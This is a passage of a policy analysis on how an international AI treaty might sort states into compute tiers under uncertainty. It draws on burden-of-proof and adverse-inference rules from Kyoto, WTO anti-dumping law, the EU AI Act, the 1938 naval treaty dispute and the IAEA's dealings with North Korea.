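In the earlier example, Tier 1 cost State A 1 unit a year and Tier 2 cost it 4, so over-classification costs 3. Suppose that missing a Tier 2 stock costs the other parties three times as much, or 9. The cut-off is then 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. State A has a 30% chance of holding a Tier 2 stock, so it moves up to Tier 2. The expected cost of error is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 if it is placed in Tier 2 and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 if it is placed in Tier 1. If the two errors are equally costly, the cut-off is 50% and State A stays in Tier 1.

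Equivalently, with a cut-off of 25%, a state moves up when the 75th percentile of its range reaches the threshold. State A's 75th percentile is about 106,000 chips, or 1.33 times its median, so the technical body would treat it as having that many.

The last column of the table shows how much a given cost ratio lowers the threshold for a state whose range is as wide as State A's.

| How many times worse it is to miss a Tier 2 state | Cut-off | State A's tier | Median estimate at which a state enters Tier 2 |
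|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Tier 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 33% | Tier 1 | 83,000 |
| 3 | 25% | Tier 2 | 75,000 |
| 9 | 10% | Tier 2 | 58,000 |

The calculation simplifies by treating every missed stock as equally bad, although missing 500,000 chips is much worse than missing 101,000. This hardly matters for State A, which has only about a 1.5% chance of having more than 200,000 chips. If its range were 20,000 to 320,000, that chance would be about 14%, and a careful technical body would give larger misses extra weight.

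The formula also suggests a reason for splitting the duties. Inspections and reports place a burden of 1 unit on State A, and payments and its other duties place a burden of 2. Suppose that, of the 9 units of harm from missing a Tier 2 stock, 7 come from the lack of inspections and 2 from unpaid dues. The cut-off for inspections is then 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%, and the cut-off for dues is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. If there is a 30% chance that State A has a Tier 2 stock, it should admit inspectors and keep paying as a Tier 1 country. The split default already treats silent states this way, and the estimated chance shows which of them to inspect first.

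### The Kyoto Protocol's adjustments

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol is the closest precedent for a deliberately unfavourable estimate. It set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, so a government could make its target easier to meet by leaving a source out of its inventory. Article 5.2 allowed for adjustments in such cases, and the parties agreed on the method in 2005.

Expert reviewers first told the government what was missing or wrong and gave it a chance to fix the problem. If it did not, they substituted their own estimate, which they could base on the country's earlier data, international statistics or figures from similar countries.

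The Kyoto reviewers then multiplied the estimate by a "conservativeness factor". The factor raised the estimate for years in which the limit applied and lowered it for the base year, since a lower starting point made the target stricter. It grew with the uncertainty of the data, from 1.02 for sources with the most certain data to 1.37 for those with the least. These values are close to what a 75th-percentile rule would give, and State A's 1.33 would be near the top of the scale. Under the cost rule, the reviewers acted as if an underestimate were about three times as bad as an overestimate, though the negotiators may not have thought of it that way.

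The factors gave any government that could produce its own figure a good reason to do so before the reviewers produced a less favourable one. A country could also lose the right to trade emissions if adjustments added more than 7% to its emissions in a single year.

An AI treaty could copy most of this, but the effects would be harsher. If a source made up 2% of a country's emissions, a factor of 1.37 raised the country's total by less than 1%, and the government could buy the difference on the carbon market. State A's estimate covers its whole stock of chips, and raising it by a third takes State A over a threshold that quadruples its duties. The parties could avoid this jump for payments by charging in proportion to estimated compute, so that State A would pay for 106,000 chips instead of 80,000.

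### Who sets the cost ratio

State A's tier depends on how much worse a miss is considered than a needless promotion. At 30%, State A changes tier once a miss counts as about 2.4 times as bad. Two sensible officials would therefore put it in different tiers if one considered a miss twice as bad and the other three times as bad.

The parties should set the ratio, because how bad it is to miss a data centre is a political question. If the technical body chose the ratio for each state, it could pick one to get the result it wanted, and governments would suspect it of doing so. Governments that expect to file late will want a ratio near 1, while their rivals will want a high one. Agreeing on the ratio before the first estimates exist would therefore help, since few governments can be sure at that point which ratio will favour them. The parties could set a separate ratio for the Tier 3 threshold,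 where a miss is presumably more dangerous.

Diplomats may find "three times as costly" too abstract to explain to a minister. They can instead say that one in four states right at the cut-off really belongs in Tier 2, so the parties accept three needless promotions there to catch one large stock.

Even with a fixed ratio, analysts have some discretion because the width of the range also affects the result. Suppose they keep the median of 80,000 but narrow the range to 50,000–128,000. State A's chance of belonging in Tier 2 falls to 22%, and it stays in Tier 1. If they widen the range to 20,000–320,000, the chance rises to 40%. A wider range is fair when State A has blocked every source of information, but it may also result from poor analysis.

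The Kyoto solution is sensible here because reviewers looked up the factor in a table, so they couldn't invent a degree of uncertainty for a particular country. The parties to an AI treaty could set one uplift for states where delivery and electricity data both yield an estimate, and a larger one where the technical body has only one source. Such a table will be crude and will sometimes over-classify states like State A, whose real uncertainty is smaller than the uplift implies. The rules on the burden of proof would have to settle who must disprove the resulting estimate.

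### Keeping states from flipping between tiers

The estimate of a state's compute can change even when its stock of chips doesn't. Suppose the technical body's median for State A is 80,000 in the first year, 72,000 in the second and 78,000 in the third, with the same relative range each year. The chance that State A belongs in Tier 2 is 30%, then 22%, then 28%. With a single cut-off of 25%, State A would enter Tier 2, leave it and enter it again because of changes of about 10%, which are smaller than the error in Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each time, inspectors would have to install or remove their equipment and somebody would have to redo the budget.

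The usual remedy is to set two cut-offs, one for moving up a tier and a lower one for moving down. Given its range, State A might move up at 25%, which corresponds to an estimate of about 75,000, and move down only below 10%, or about 58,000. It would then have stayed in Tier 2 for all three years.

The UN applies a similar rule to its list of least developed countries. A country normally has to meet the conditions for leaving the list at two reviews in a row, three years apart, and the income threshold for leaving is 20% higher than the one for joining. This protects a poor country from losing its benefits after one good year. In an AI treaty, such a rule would work against the state, because the higher tier is the more burdensome one. A state with a true stock of 60,000 could be kept in Tier 2 for years unless it filed a figure that inspectors could confirm.

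Delaying moves upwards makes less sense. Requiring two high estimates in a row before a state moves up would prevent some mistakes, but at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a state with 110,000 chips could have 275,000 by the second estimate.

Changes in method can also make states flip between tiers. In January 2026 You and colleagues revised their model of Google's AI chips after advice from experts, and the estimated computing power rose by 36% although the number of chips rose by only 5%. In April, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded the correction of an error in the data on Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Researchers should make such corrections as soon as they find them, but if a treaty body did the same, a new formula could move a dozen states to different tiers at once, even if no chips had crossed a border. The body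 would do better to freeze the method for each year's tiers, publish the results of the old and new methods side by side, and switch at the next cut-off date.

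## Burden of proof and adverse inference

Suppose the technical body applies its uplift to State A's estimate of 80,000 and plans to place the country in Tier 2 based on the resulting figure of 106,000. State A's ambassador replies that the true number is 60,000 but provides no evidence. If neither side can support its figure any further, the treaty needs a rule for which side loses the dispute.

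The party that carries the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses the point if it doesn't. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence has to be. A treaty could put the burden on State A and still accept evidence as weak as a letter from the electricity regulator. The parties also need a rule on adverse inference, which here means concluding that State A has more chips because it withheld information about them. It helps to negotiate these points separately, since a government that would never let others treat its silence as guilt might still agree to file a list of its data centres.

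### Who should carry the burden

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on State A is that it holds the facts. Its ministry can order a handful of operators to send in their inventories, while the technical body can only estimate the stock from outside. The burden also gives State A a reason to keep records. If the technical body had to prove its figure, State A would benefit from recording less and even from destroying invoices. For the same reason, tax authorities make people keep receipts for the deductions they claim.

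When State A joined the treaty, it agreed to the rule that sorts states into tiers, including the burden of proof. This weakens the objection a foreign ministry would probably raise, that State A had 30,000 H100-equivalents and belonged in Tier 1 when it joined, so it consented only to that tier's duties. The objection has much more force for states outside the treaty, which agreed to neither the duties nor the rule.

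The burden also falls hardest on governments with few officials, who could end up in Tier 2 simply because nobody could find the file.

The most serious objection is that nobody can prove an absence. State A can open four data centres and let inspectors count 60,000 H100-equivalents, but it can't show that there is no fifth. Iraq faced this problem in December 2002, when it gave UN inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages and insisted that it had no banned weapons. The inspectors could not account for thousands of old chemical bombs, and the American and British governments took such gaps as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. After the invasion, the American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed much of the material in 1991 without keeping proper records.

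An AI treaty can avoid most of this trouble if the technical body names the shipments or buildings behind its estimate, as it would in any dispute over a declaration. State A would then need to account only for the 20,000 H100-equivalents between its declared figure and the estimate, by showing where those chips are or that their owners resold or scrapped them. If the technical body can't identify a shipment, a building or a power line, a complete declaration should stand.

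A prima facie case is an opening case with enough evidence to win if the other side doesn't answer. It need not be elaborate. In a dispute over Mexican duties on American rice, Mexico complained that the United States had submitted only the text of the Mexican trade law it was challenging. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, found that the text, with an explanation of how it worked, was enough.

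### How strong the evidence must be

In an English civil case, a party wins if its version is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which most people would put well above 90%, although judges avoid numbers. American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

The 25% cut-off from the cost-of-error rule is lower than any of these. If State A had a 30% chance of belonging in Tier 2, it would be placed there even though it more probably belongs in Tier 1, which many lawyers would find odd. The cut-off is defensible because placing a state in a tier does not accuse it of wrongdoing. But it makes it harder for State A to stay in Tier 1, since the state must show a probability of more than 75% that it belongs there. Once State A is in Tier 2, the cut-off for moving down is lower still, so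 it must show a probability of 90%.

A penalty implies wrongdoing, so if the technical body wants to fine State A for hiding a data centre, something like clear and convincing evidence seems right. Evidence that falls well short of that standard could still justify sending inspectors.

The International Court of Justice faced a similar imbalance in its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers, and Britain had to show that Albania knew about the mines. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because Britain could not investigate there, the Court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. That strict standard made sense because the Court was deciding whether Albania had done wrong. A treaty could let the technical body use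 indirect evidence wherever State A keeps it out, without adopting the Court's standard of proof.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Whether State A's silence should raise the 30% depends on how much more often states with large stocks stay silent than states with small ones. The calculation is easiest in odds, where 30% is 3 to 7:

Odds after the silence = odds before × (chance that a Tier 2 state stays silent ÷ chance that a Tier 1 state does)

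The percentages in the table are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the kind of silence.

| What State A does | Chance if it belongs in Tier 2 | Chance if it belongs in Tier 1 | New chance that it belongs in Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the deadline, as poor countries with few chips often do | 20% | 40% | 18% |
| Misses the deadline, as all kinds of countries do equally often | 30% | 30% | 30% |
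| Declines a dated visit to named sites | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Declines the visit, having always refused foreign inspectors | 90% | 80% | 33% |

A missed deadline can be a sign that a country has fewer chips, because countries whose statistics offices have lost most of their staff rarely have huge data centres. Refusing a specific visit is much stronger grounds for suspicion, unless the government refuses all visits on principle. Even then, a 56% probability would be more than enough to place the country in Tier 2, but far too low to justify a fine.

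Nobody has real percentages of this kind for compute, so for now any number the technical body assigns to a refusal is a guess. After some years it could calculate them from the records of states that at first did not report and later filed figures that inspectors confirmed.

An adverse inference could also count State A's failure to file a declaration against it twice. The missing declaration is one reason the range is so wide, and the uplift reaches Tier 2 because the range is wide. If the technical body raises the estimate again, it should do so because of something new, such as the refused visit.

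### "Facts available" in anti-dumping law

National trade officials routinely draw conclusions from missing data. A government may put an anti-dumping duty on goods that a foreign company sells abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually their price in the company's home market. To calculate the gap, officials need the company's sales records, which they can't seize in another country. If the company withholds necessary information, Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets them use the "facts available". Those facts may come from the competitors who asked for the duty and want it to be as high as possible.

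The agreement's Annex II therefore restrains the officials. Its text appears in a WTO index of rulings on the annex, current to December 2021:

- Officials should specify the information they need in detail, and make sure the company knows they may use other facts if it doesn't reply.
- They should take account of information that is verifiable and on time, and shouldn't disregard an imperfect answer if the company did its best.
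- If they reject evidence, they should say why and let the company explain.
- They should treat second-hand information with "special circumspection" and check it against independent sources where they can.

Under the annex, a company that withholds information may also end up with a worse result than if it had cooperated. The rice dispute was partly about how much worse that result could be. For any producer that failed to appear, sent incomplete data or hadn't exported during the period, Mexico's law required its economy ministry to apply the highest margin it could derive from the facts available.

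The Appellate Body found this inconsistent with WTO rules. The ministry had to apply the highest margin even to producers that had never received a questionnaire, ignore partial information that pointed to a lower margin, and rely on facts it considered doubtful if those gave the highest margin.

The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a clause that puts every state that does not respond at the top of its range, which for State A is 160,000. This would be simple to apply and hard to exploit, and some negotiators would no doubt like it. But it would treat a government that never received the letter the same as one that deliberately ignored it.

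The Appellate Body returned to the question in a 2014 ruling on American duties on Indian steel. IELP Blog's *US-Carbon Steel (India) (DS436), and US-CVD (China) (DS437)* (2015), a guest post on a trade-law site, quotes its view that choosing replacement facts takes "a process of reasoning and evaluation". The aim is an accurate result, and an uplift of a third doesn't quite meet that test because it deliberately exceeds the best estimate. An AI treaty has a reason to err upwards that a trade ministry lacks, because a missed data centre could be dangerous, while a duty that is too low loses an industry some sales. Still, the technical body should publish the accurate estimate and the uplift as two separate numbers, so that State A can tell whether to dispute the evidence or the policy.

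Officials can also lose the right to substitute other facts for a company's missing data. In a case that South Korea brought against the United States, a WTO panel described cooperation as a "two-way process". Hyundai Steel had repeatedly told the US Commerce Department about difficulties in reporting certain sales, and the department had not dealt with them, so it was not entitled to use other facts. On a different set of sales, the panel sided with the department because the figures were unverifiable, regardless of how hard the company had tried.

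Both halves would carry over well. If State A's only official asks the technical body how to convert a chip that isn't in the treaty's table and gets no reply, the body can't later treat the missing figure as a refusal to report. If State A sends a total without a list of sites, the body may set the total aside, even if State A sent it in good faith.

In the same case, the department had rejected another company's data without giving it a chance to explain. An American petitioner had criticised the data and the company had answered, but the panel held that this exchange did not relieve the department of its own duty to give the company that chance. Similarly, in an AI treaty, a rival's speech about gaps in State A's declaration shouldn't count as notice, and the technical body has to write to State A itself.

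These rules restrain investigators who work for one side, the importing country. An international technical body should be less partial, so the parties could perhaps set somewhat looser limits on it. But the body should treat intelligence from a rival government, the nearest equivalent to a competitor's complaint, with the same circumspection.

### The AI Act's presumption

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute figure to classify AI models, though not countries. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That puts it in a stricter class, models with systemic risk. At full rated speed, 30,000 H100s could do 10^25 operations in about four days.

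A presumption is a conclusion that stands until someone disproves it, and here the company must disprove it. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets it attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the classification stands, according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. If the company does not notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out that the condition is met.

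Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, confirms that the Commission's 2025 guidelines put the burden of rebuttal on the company. The burden is heavy because, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a company can't succeed by showing that it has reduced the risk, and the Commission has wide discretion over what counts as one of the most advanced models.

The presumption is that a large training run produces a dangerous model. The number of operations is not really in doubt, since the company can count them. A treaty that copied this presumption in full would let State A argue that its 120,000 chips are harmless because they are spread across four hundred hospitals. That might well be true, but allowing the argument would replace a count with a debate about capabilities, which governments with large delegations would tend to win. It seems better to let State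 A dispute the chip count when its tier is at stake, and to consider the hospitals when deciding how often to inspect.

According to Orrick's summary, a company may also have to notify before it has finished training the model. A treaty could similarly require a state to give notice when it approves a data centre that would take it over a threshold. The technical body would then have a figure on file before the chips arrived, and would have to infer less if the state later stopped reporting.

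### Users that Zalando could not separate

In the Zalando case, the parties disputed the number of users. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform takes on extra duties once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the other sellers' part counts as a platform, so only people who had seen those sellers' offers counted towards the 45 million.

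The European Commission counted everyone who used Zalando's site, more than 83 million people, as having seen outside sellers' offers. Zalando put the number at about 30 million, based on those sellers' share of sales, but it could not tell who had seen which offers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as having seen them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). Gouache's *Presumption of Exposure to Third-Party Content*, a law firm's note, describes the result as a presumption.

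The true number lay between the two figures. Zalando was over the 45 million threshold if at least 54% of its visitors had seen an outside seller's offer. Its own figure of 30 million implies 36%, but that is a share of sales, and visitors who see an offer without buying anything also count. So its figure was probably too low, though nobody could say whether the true number was above the threshold.

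Zalando was partly responsible for the gap. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, both used a single page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando had designed the page and could in principle have redesigned it to make counting possible.

The same thing could easily happen with electricity. If State A's 140-megawatt data centres are full of B200 chips, they hold about 140,000 H100-equivalents, which puts the state in Tier 2. If a third of the power runs ordinary web servers, the figure drops to about 93,000, which puts it in Tier 1. State A says a third of the power does run web servers, but the buildings share one meter. Under the General Court's reasoning, the technical body could count all of the power as running AI chips.

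That would be fair if State A could have fitted a second meter, which costs little compared with the chips, but unfair if the figures came from a data centre in territory that the government lost last spring. The General Court did not have to consider such a case, because Zalando was a large company in peacetime with full control of its website.

MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reported that Zalando would appeal the ruling, partly because the method of counting users remained unclear. The complaint has some merit, since a presumption against a party that failed to separate two numbers is much easier to defend if the party had been told beforehand which numbers to separate. The technical body should publish its counting rules at least a year before it relies on them against anyone.

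### Japan's battleships in 1938

A state outside the treaty may have no duty to answer questions from its members. The London naval treaty of 1936 (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) limited battleships to 35,000 tons each, not counting fuel. Parties had to send one another their building programmes every year, and the details of each ship at least four months before they began work on it. Japan had walked out of the conference and had not signed, so the treaty did not require it to report its ships.

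By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building far bigger ships. A question in the British Parliament mentioned 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), and Time magazine gave 46,000. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances. Japan refused on 12 February, eight days before the deadline.

*Details Refused*, a press cable in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, summarises Japan's reply. Japan objected that the three powers were treating it as a violator of treaties it hadn't signed. It also saw no logic in assuming it was building oversized ships just because it would not supply information.

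Japan had a reasonable argument on this narrow point. It had argued at the London conference that exchanging information was pointless without a limit on total numbers, so it might have refused to share information whatever it was building. A refusal like that is weak evidence of what it was building, and the newspaper reports were probably better evidence.

A 1938 memorandum by Pierrepont Moffat of the State Department records the view of Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London. Davis thought the United States could not certify that Japan had authorised, built or acquired ships that exceeded the treaty's limits, which was the ground Article 25 required. He preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances that materially affected national security. Article 25 lifted the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, while Article 26 lifted them only for the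 current year's programme. The treaty therefore required more proof for the longer exemption, and an AI treaty could sensibly do the same.

The parties nevertheless used Article 25. The treaty did not raise the tonnage limit automatically, according to Navy General Board, so they had to negotiate an increase, and some were reluctant. France had declared in April that it would exceed 35,000 tons only if another European power did so first, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. On 30 June, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard records the First Lord of the Admiralty telling the Commons that this was more than Britain had wanted, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the present. His statement gave no evidence about Japanese ships. Germany signed similar terms that day, and Italy joined in December, as UK Parliament's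 *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows.

Japan began planning the Yamato class of battleships around 1934, according to the encyclopaedia article *London Naval Treaties*. Japan laid down the first ship in November 1937, three months before it refused to answer. Histories usually give the Yamato's displacement, measured as the treaty specified, as about 64,000 tons. The three powers were right that Japan had exceeded 35,000 tons, but the ship was about 18,000 tons heavier than the figure in *Time* and 19,000 tons above their new limit.

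A refusal can help to show that a state is over a threshold, but it is very weak evidence of how far over. If the technical body concludes from a refused visit that State A has at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, it still has no reason to assume that State A has fewer than a million, so it should keep investigating.

The three powers imposed nothing on Japan and changed only their own obligations, which is about as far as parties can go with an outsider. This still weakened the treaty, since every party was then allowed to build larger ships because of one country that had never joined. An AI treaty that raised its thresholds whenever a non-member stayed silent would soon have little left to enforce. Releasing parties from their limits for one year at a time, as under Article 26, would do less damage.

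Fear of provoking the silent state was a weaker reason to hold back than it seemed at the time. In April 1938 Japanese naval circles were saying that the American decision would force Japan to build bigger ships, but Japan had already been building the Yamato for five months.

### Matching the presumption to the state

Anti-dumping law supports requiring notice and a chance to answer before anyone draws conclusions from silence. The EU cases support putting the burden of proof on whoever holds the records, provided that party could have kept better ones. The 1938 case supports drawing an inference only about the threshold. An AI treaty can combine these rules by making its presumption stronger for states that are better able to report.

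| State's situation | What stands until someone disproves it | What the technical body may infer from silence after notice |
|---|---|---|
| It has filed verified figures before, or its chips belong to operators with inventories | The published estimate plus the uplift | That the listed chips are in the country |
| It has no count but admits technicians | The last verified tier, unless a higher one is more likely than not | Nothing |
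| A war or disaster keeps everyone out | The last verified tier, unless records show that many new chips have arrived | Nothing |

The 50% cut-off in the second row comes from applying the cost-of-error rule with both mistakes weighted equally. This seems right where four times the duties would overwhelm a small ministry. These presumptions decide only payments and other obligations, because the split default already gives inspectors access.

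Governments will be tempted to understate their ability to report. Judging that ability by general measures such as income per person would make this worse, since a poor country with one foreign-built site of 100,000 chips needs only one inventory from one company, while a rich country with three hundred university clusters may struggle to report. The treaty could presume that any state can report on a site with more than, say, 10,000 chips, and keep the lighter rules for scattered hardware, which matters less.

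The notice can follow trade law closely. WTO rules give companies at least 30 days to reply to a questionnaire, normally counted from receipt. A letter is treated as received a week after officials send it to the company or its country's diplomats. Mexico's law counted 28 working days from the publication of the opening notice, so a producer that learned of the case late had less time to reply, and the Appellate Body ruled against that too. For State A, the 30 days should start when its embassy receives the list of shipments. If the technical body rejects the reply, it should give its reasons and allow one more answer, perhaps within two weeks, because the tiers have to be ready by a fixed date.

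Suppose State A replies on the twenty-ninth day with invoices showing that its companies resold 15,000 of the 20,000 disputed H100-equivalents abroad, and the buyers' customs records match. The technical body subtracts 15,000 from its estimate of 80,000 and applies the uplift to the remaining 65,000. The result is about 86,000, and State A stays in Tier 1.

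## Disputed figures and how a state can contest them

State A's invoices settled a dispute about quantity, meaning how many chips were in the country. They would have been little help in a dispute about attribution, where both sides accept the count but disagree about which state the chips belong to. Attribution disputes can change a state's tier just as easily.

Inspectors can usually settle a dispute about the quantity of compute by counting the hardware again. A dispute about which state the compute should be attributed to can continue even after they have photographed every serial number, because attribution depends on a rule.

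### One data centre and three states

Suppose inspectors find 110,000 H100-equivalents in State A, and nobody disputes the count. Of these, 60,000 are in one new data centre, which a company from State B owns and rents entirely to customers in State C. State B has 950,000 other H100-equivalents and State C has 70,000. The tier thresholds are still 100,000 and 1 million.

| State | Without the data centre | Counted by location | Counted by owner | Counted by user |
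|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the host | 50,000 | 110,000 (Tier 2) | 50,000 (Tier 1) | 50,000 (Tier 1) |
| B, home of the owner | 950,000 | 950,000 (Tier 2) | 1,010,000 (Tier 3) | 950,000 (Tier 2) |
| C, home of the users | 70,000 | 70,000 (Tier 1) | 70,000 (Tier 1) | 130,000 (Tier 2) |

Each government has a reasonable argument for leaving the site out of its declaration. State A supplies only land and electricity, State B has no inspectors there, and State C owns no chips. If the treaty has no attribution rule, all three could file honestly and no state would count the site's 60,000 chips.

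A group at the Oxford Internet Institute that studies compute sovereignty, a country's control over the computing power it depends on, distinguishes where the data centres are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies made the chips. Classifying chips by the maker's country is useful for studying dependence but would be useless for tiers, because it would assign most of the world's AI chips to the United States. The group's scheme has no category for the user, whom American export regulators now watch most closely.

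The user probably has the most direct influence on the risk, because it decides what to train. But users change, and some rent through resellers, so the chips' owner may not know who they are. The treaty would also have to define use, including whether to count the peak or the average. If State C's companies rent the 60,000 chips for four months of the year, State C has 130,000 at its peak, which is Tier 2, and an average of 90,000 over the year, which is Tier 1.

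Ownership is more stable, but a company can change it on paper by selling the building to a subsidiary in another country.

Location seems the best basis for tiers because it is the easiest to check and only the host state can let inspectors in or cut off the power. But State C could then rent a million chips abroad, about as many as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers rent, and stay in Tier 1. To reduce this problem, the parties could have every state also report the chips that its companies own or rent abroad. These figures wouldn't affect the state's tier, but the technical body could compare them with the hosts' declarations, much as the IMF compares trading partners' records.

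Even a location rule must cover disputed territory. In June 2024 a member of the UN's Committee on Contributions proposed moving Mayotte's data from France to the Comoros, the Golan Heights' data from Israel to Syria, and the Chagos Archipelago's data to Mauritius. According to the UN report on the session, none of the other members supported him. He asked for a vote, but many members objected and the Committee lacked a quorum to hold one. He then dissociated himself from the results.

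The UN's statistics department has stated that it follows General Assembly resolutions and that its data imply no opinion on any territory's legal status. An AI treaty could use the same disclaimer and count each data centre towards the state that controls the territory it is in, because only that state can grant access to it. Governments that have lost territory will dislike this, but otherwise the chips there would count towards a state that can't let anyone inspect them.

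### A challenge procedure

Before its tier is final, State A has 30 days to answer the technical body's notice, and two more weeks if the body rejects its reply. A challenge begins after the body has published the year's tiers.

The classified state should be able to challenge a figure, and so should any other party, since a rival may know about a data centre that the technical body has missed. Another party would have to name a site, a shipment or a user that the figure leaves out. Without that condition, a hostile neighbour could keep State A's two officials busy all year with vague suspicions. Companies could not file challenges, but they should be able to submit their records through a government, because those records will often be the decisive evidence.

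Evidence should be judged mainly by whether somebody can check it against another record. Inventories with serial numbers, customs papers, electricity readings and an inspector's own count all meet this test. A minister's letter should count only if fire or war has destroyed the records, because it can't be checked this way. Intelligence material can be admissible if State A gets enough detail to answer it, such as the building's coordinates.

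Many of the documents will be commercially sensitive. They could go to a small panel that reads them in confidence, while the other parties see only the total and the tier. A company could black out customer names and prices, but if it blacks out so much that nobody can match a document to a customs entry, the panel should ignore that document.

Challenges also need deadlines. If the technical body publishes the tiers on 1 July, states could have 60 days to file and the panel 90 days to decide. The last decision would come by 28 November, about a month before the next count on 31 December.

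A panel of three experts, drawn by lot from a list the parties have approved, could decide each case. The draw should exclude nationals of the states involved and anyone who worked on the estimate. The panel would decide quantities and apply the attribution rule as it stands. If the rule doesn't cover a case, such as a data centre on a ship, the parties should write a new rule for the following year. If the panel wrote the rule itself, it would be making policy, and governments would start to fight over who sits on it.

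### Whether a challenge suspends the tier

Suppose the technical body moves State A from Tier 1, which costs it 1 unit a year, to Tier 2, which costs 4. A challenge can last up to five months from publication. If the challenge suspends the move for all five months, State A saves 1.25 units. If the paperwork costs a tenth of a unit, State A gains by filing a challenge even if it is certain to lose.

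Every other promoted state would do the same. The panel would fall behind, and each month of delay would make the next challenge more attractive. If cases took two years, even a hopeless challenge would save 6 units. In a dispute about quantity, delay also destroys evidence, because an owner can move chips by truck and a national stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by almost half in five months.

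If a challenge doesn't suspend the tier, a state that the technical body has wrongly promoted needlessly bears a burden of 1.25 units. The treaty can return money, but it can't undo what a rival's inspector has learned inside a data centre. The technical body also has less reason to resolve the challenge quickly, because delay doesn't harm it.

The parties could reduce both problems by treating payments and inspections differently. The tier would stay in force, but the extra payments would go into a blocked account until the panel ruled. Inspectors would keep their access, since a visit is usually the quickest way to settle a dispute about quantity. If the panel missed its deadline through no fault of State A, the extra duties would be suspended until it ruled.

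Suspension does less harm when the dispute is about which state the compute counts towards, because everyone knows where the chips are. The previous year's attribution could continue until the dispute is settled, and a new site would count towards the state that hosts it.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with nuclear programmes don't divert material to weapons. Its safeguards agreement with North Korea took effect in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods on a single occasion in 1990.

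Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Part of any stock of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from producing it.

The IAEA therefore knew that the declaration was wrong, but could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. This mattered because the Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Chip inspectors could face the same problem if a site's installation logs didn't match State A's declared purchases. The panel should then reject the declaration and use the technical body's published estimate instead.

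In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for special inspections of two undeclared sites near Yongbyon. American satellite photographs suggested that the sites held nuclear waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no nuclear role, and objected to the use of intelligence from a hostile government. The Agency's 35-government Board of Governors looked at the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. It seems to have helped the Agency that it used the photographs only to decide where to look, and based its case against North Korea's declaration on its own samples.

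North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

The procedure was fast, taking less than eleven months from the declaration to the finding. North Korea simply refused to comply. It could not use a legal dispute to gain time, because safeguards agreements of this type let the Board demand urgent action even while a dispute is pending.

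North Korea then removed much of the evidence by unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in the spring of 1994, without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made. The IAEA cut off most technical aid to North Korea in June, and the country left the Agency.

Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about the missing plutonium until a large part of the reactor project was finished, and the project never got that far. The agreement collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

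A reasonable defence of the bargain is that eight years without new plutonium at Yongbyon were worth more than an exact figure for the old stock. But the bargain also gave fuel oil and more time to a state that had refused to settle a disputed figure, and other governments could see that.

An AI treaty could improve on this record in two ways. As soon as anyone files a challenge, the state concerned should have to leave its chips and logs in place, and it should lose the case if it doesn't. Chip exporters could also agree in advance to stop shipments to any state that leaves the treaty during an open dispute. That threat would have had little effect on North Korea, which was already isolated, but it might work on State A, which imports all its chips.

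### Armenia and Decision XV/19

Most disputes over figures will be routine, and the Montreal Protocol's procedure for revising baseline data is a good model for handling them. Under Decision XV/19, adopted in 2003, a government that wants to change its baseline identifies the years in question, explains why the old figures are wrong and the new ones right, and supplies documents such as invoices, customs papers and surveys. The old figure stands until the Implementation Committee has reviewed the request and the Meeting of the Parties has approved it.

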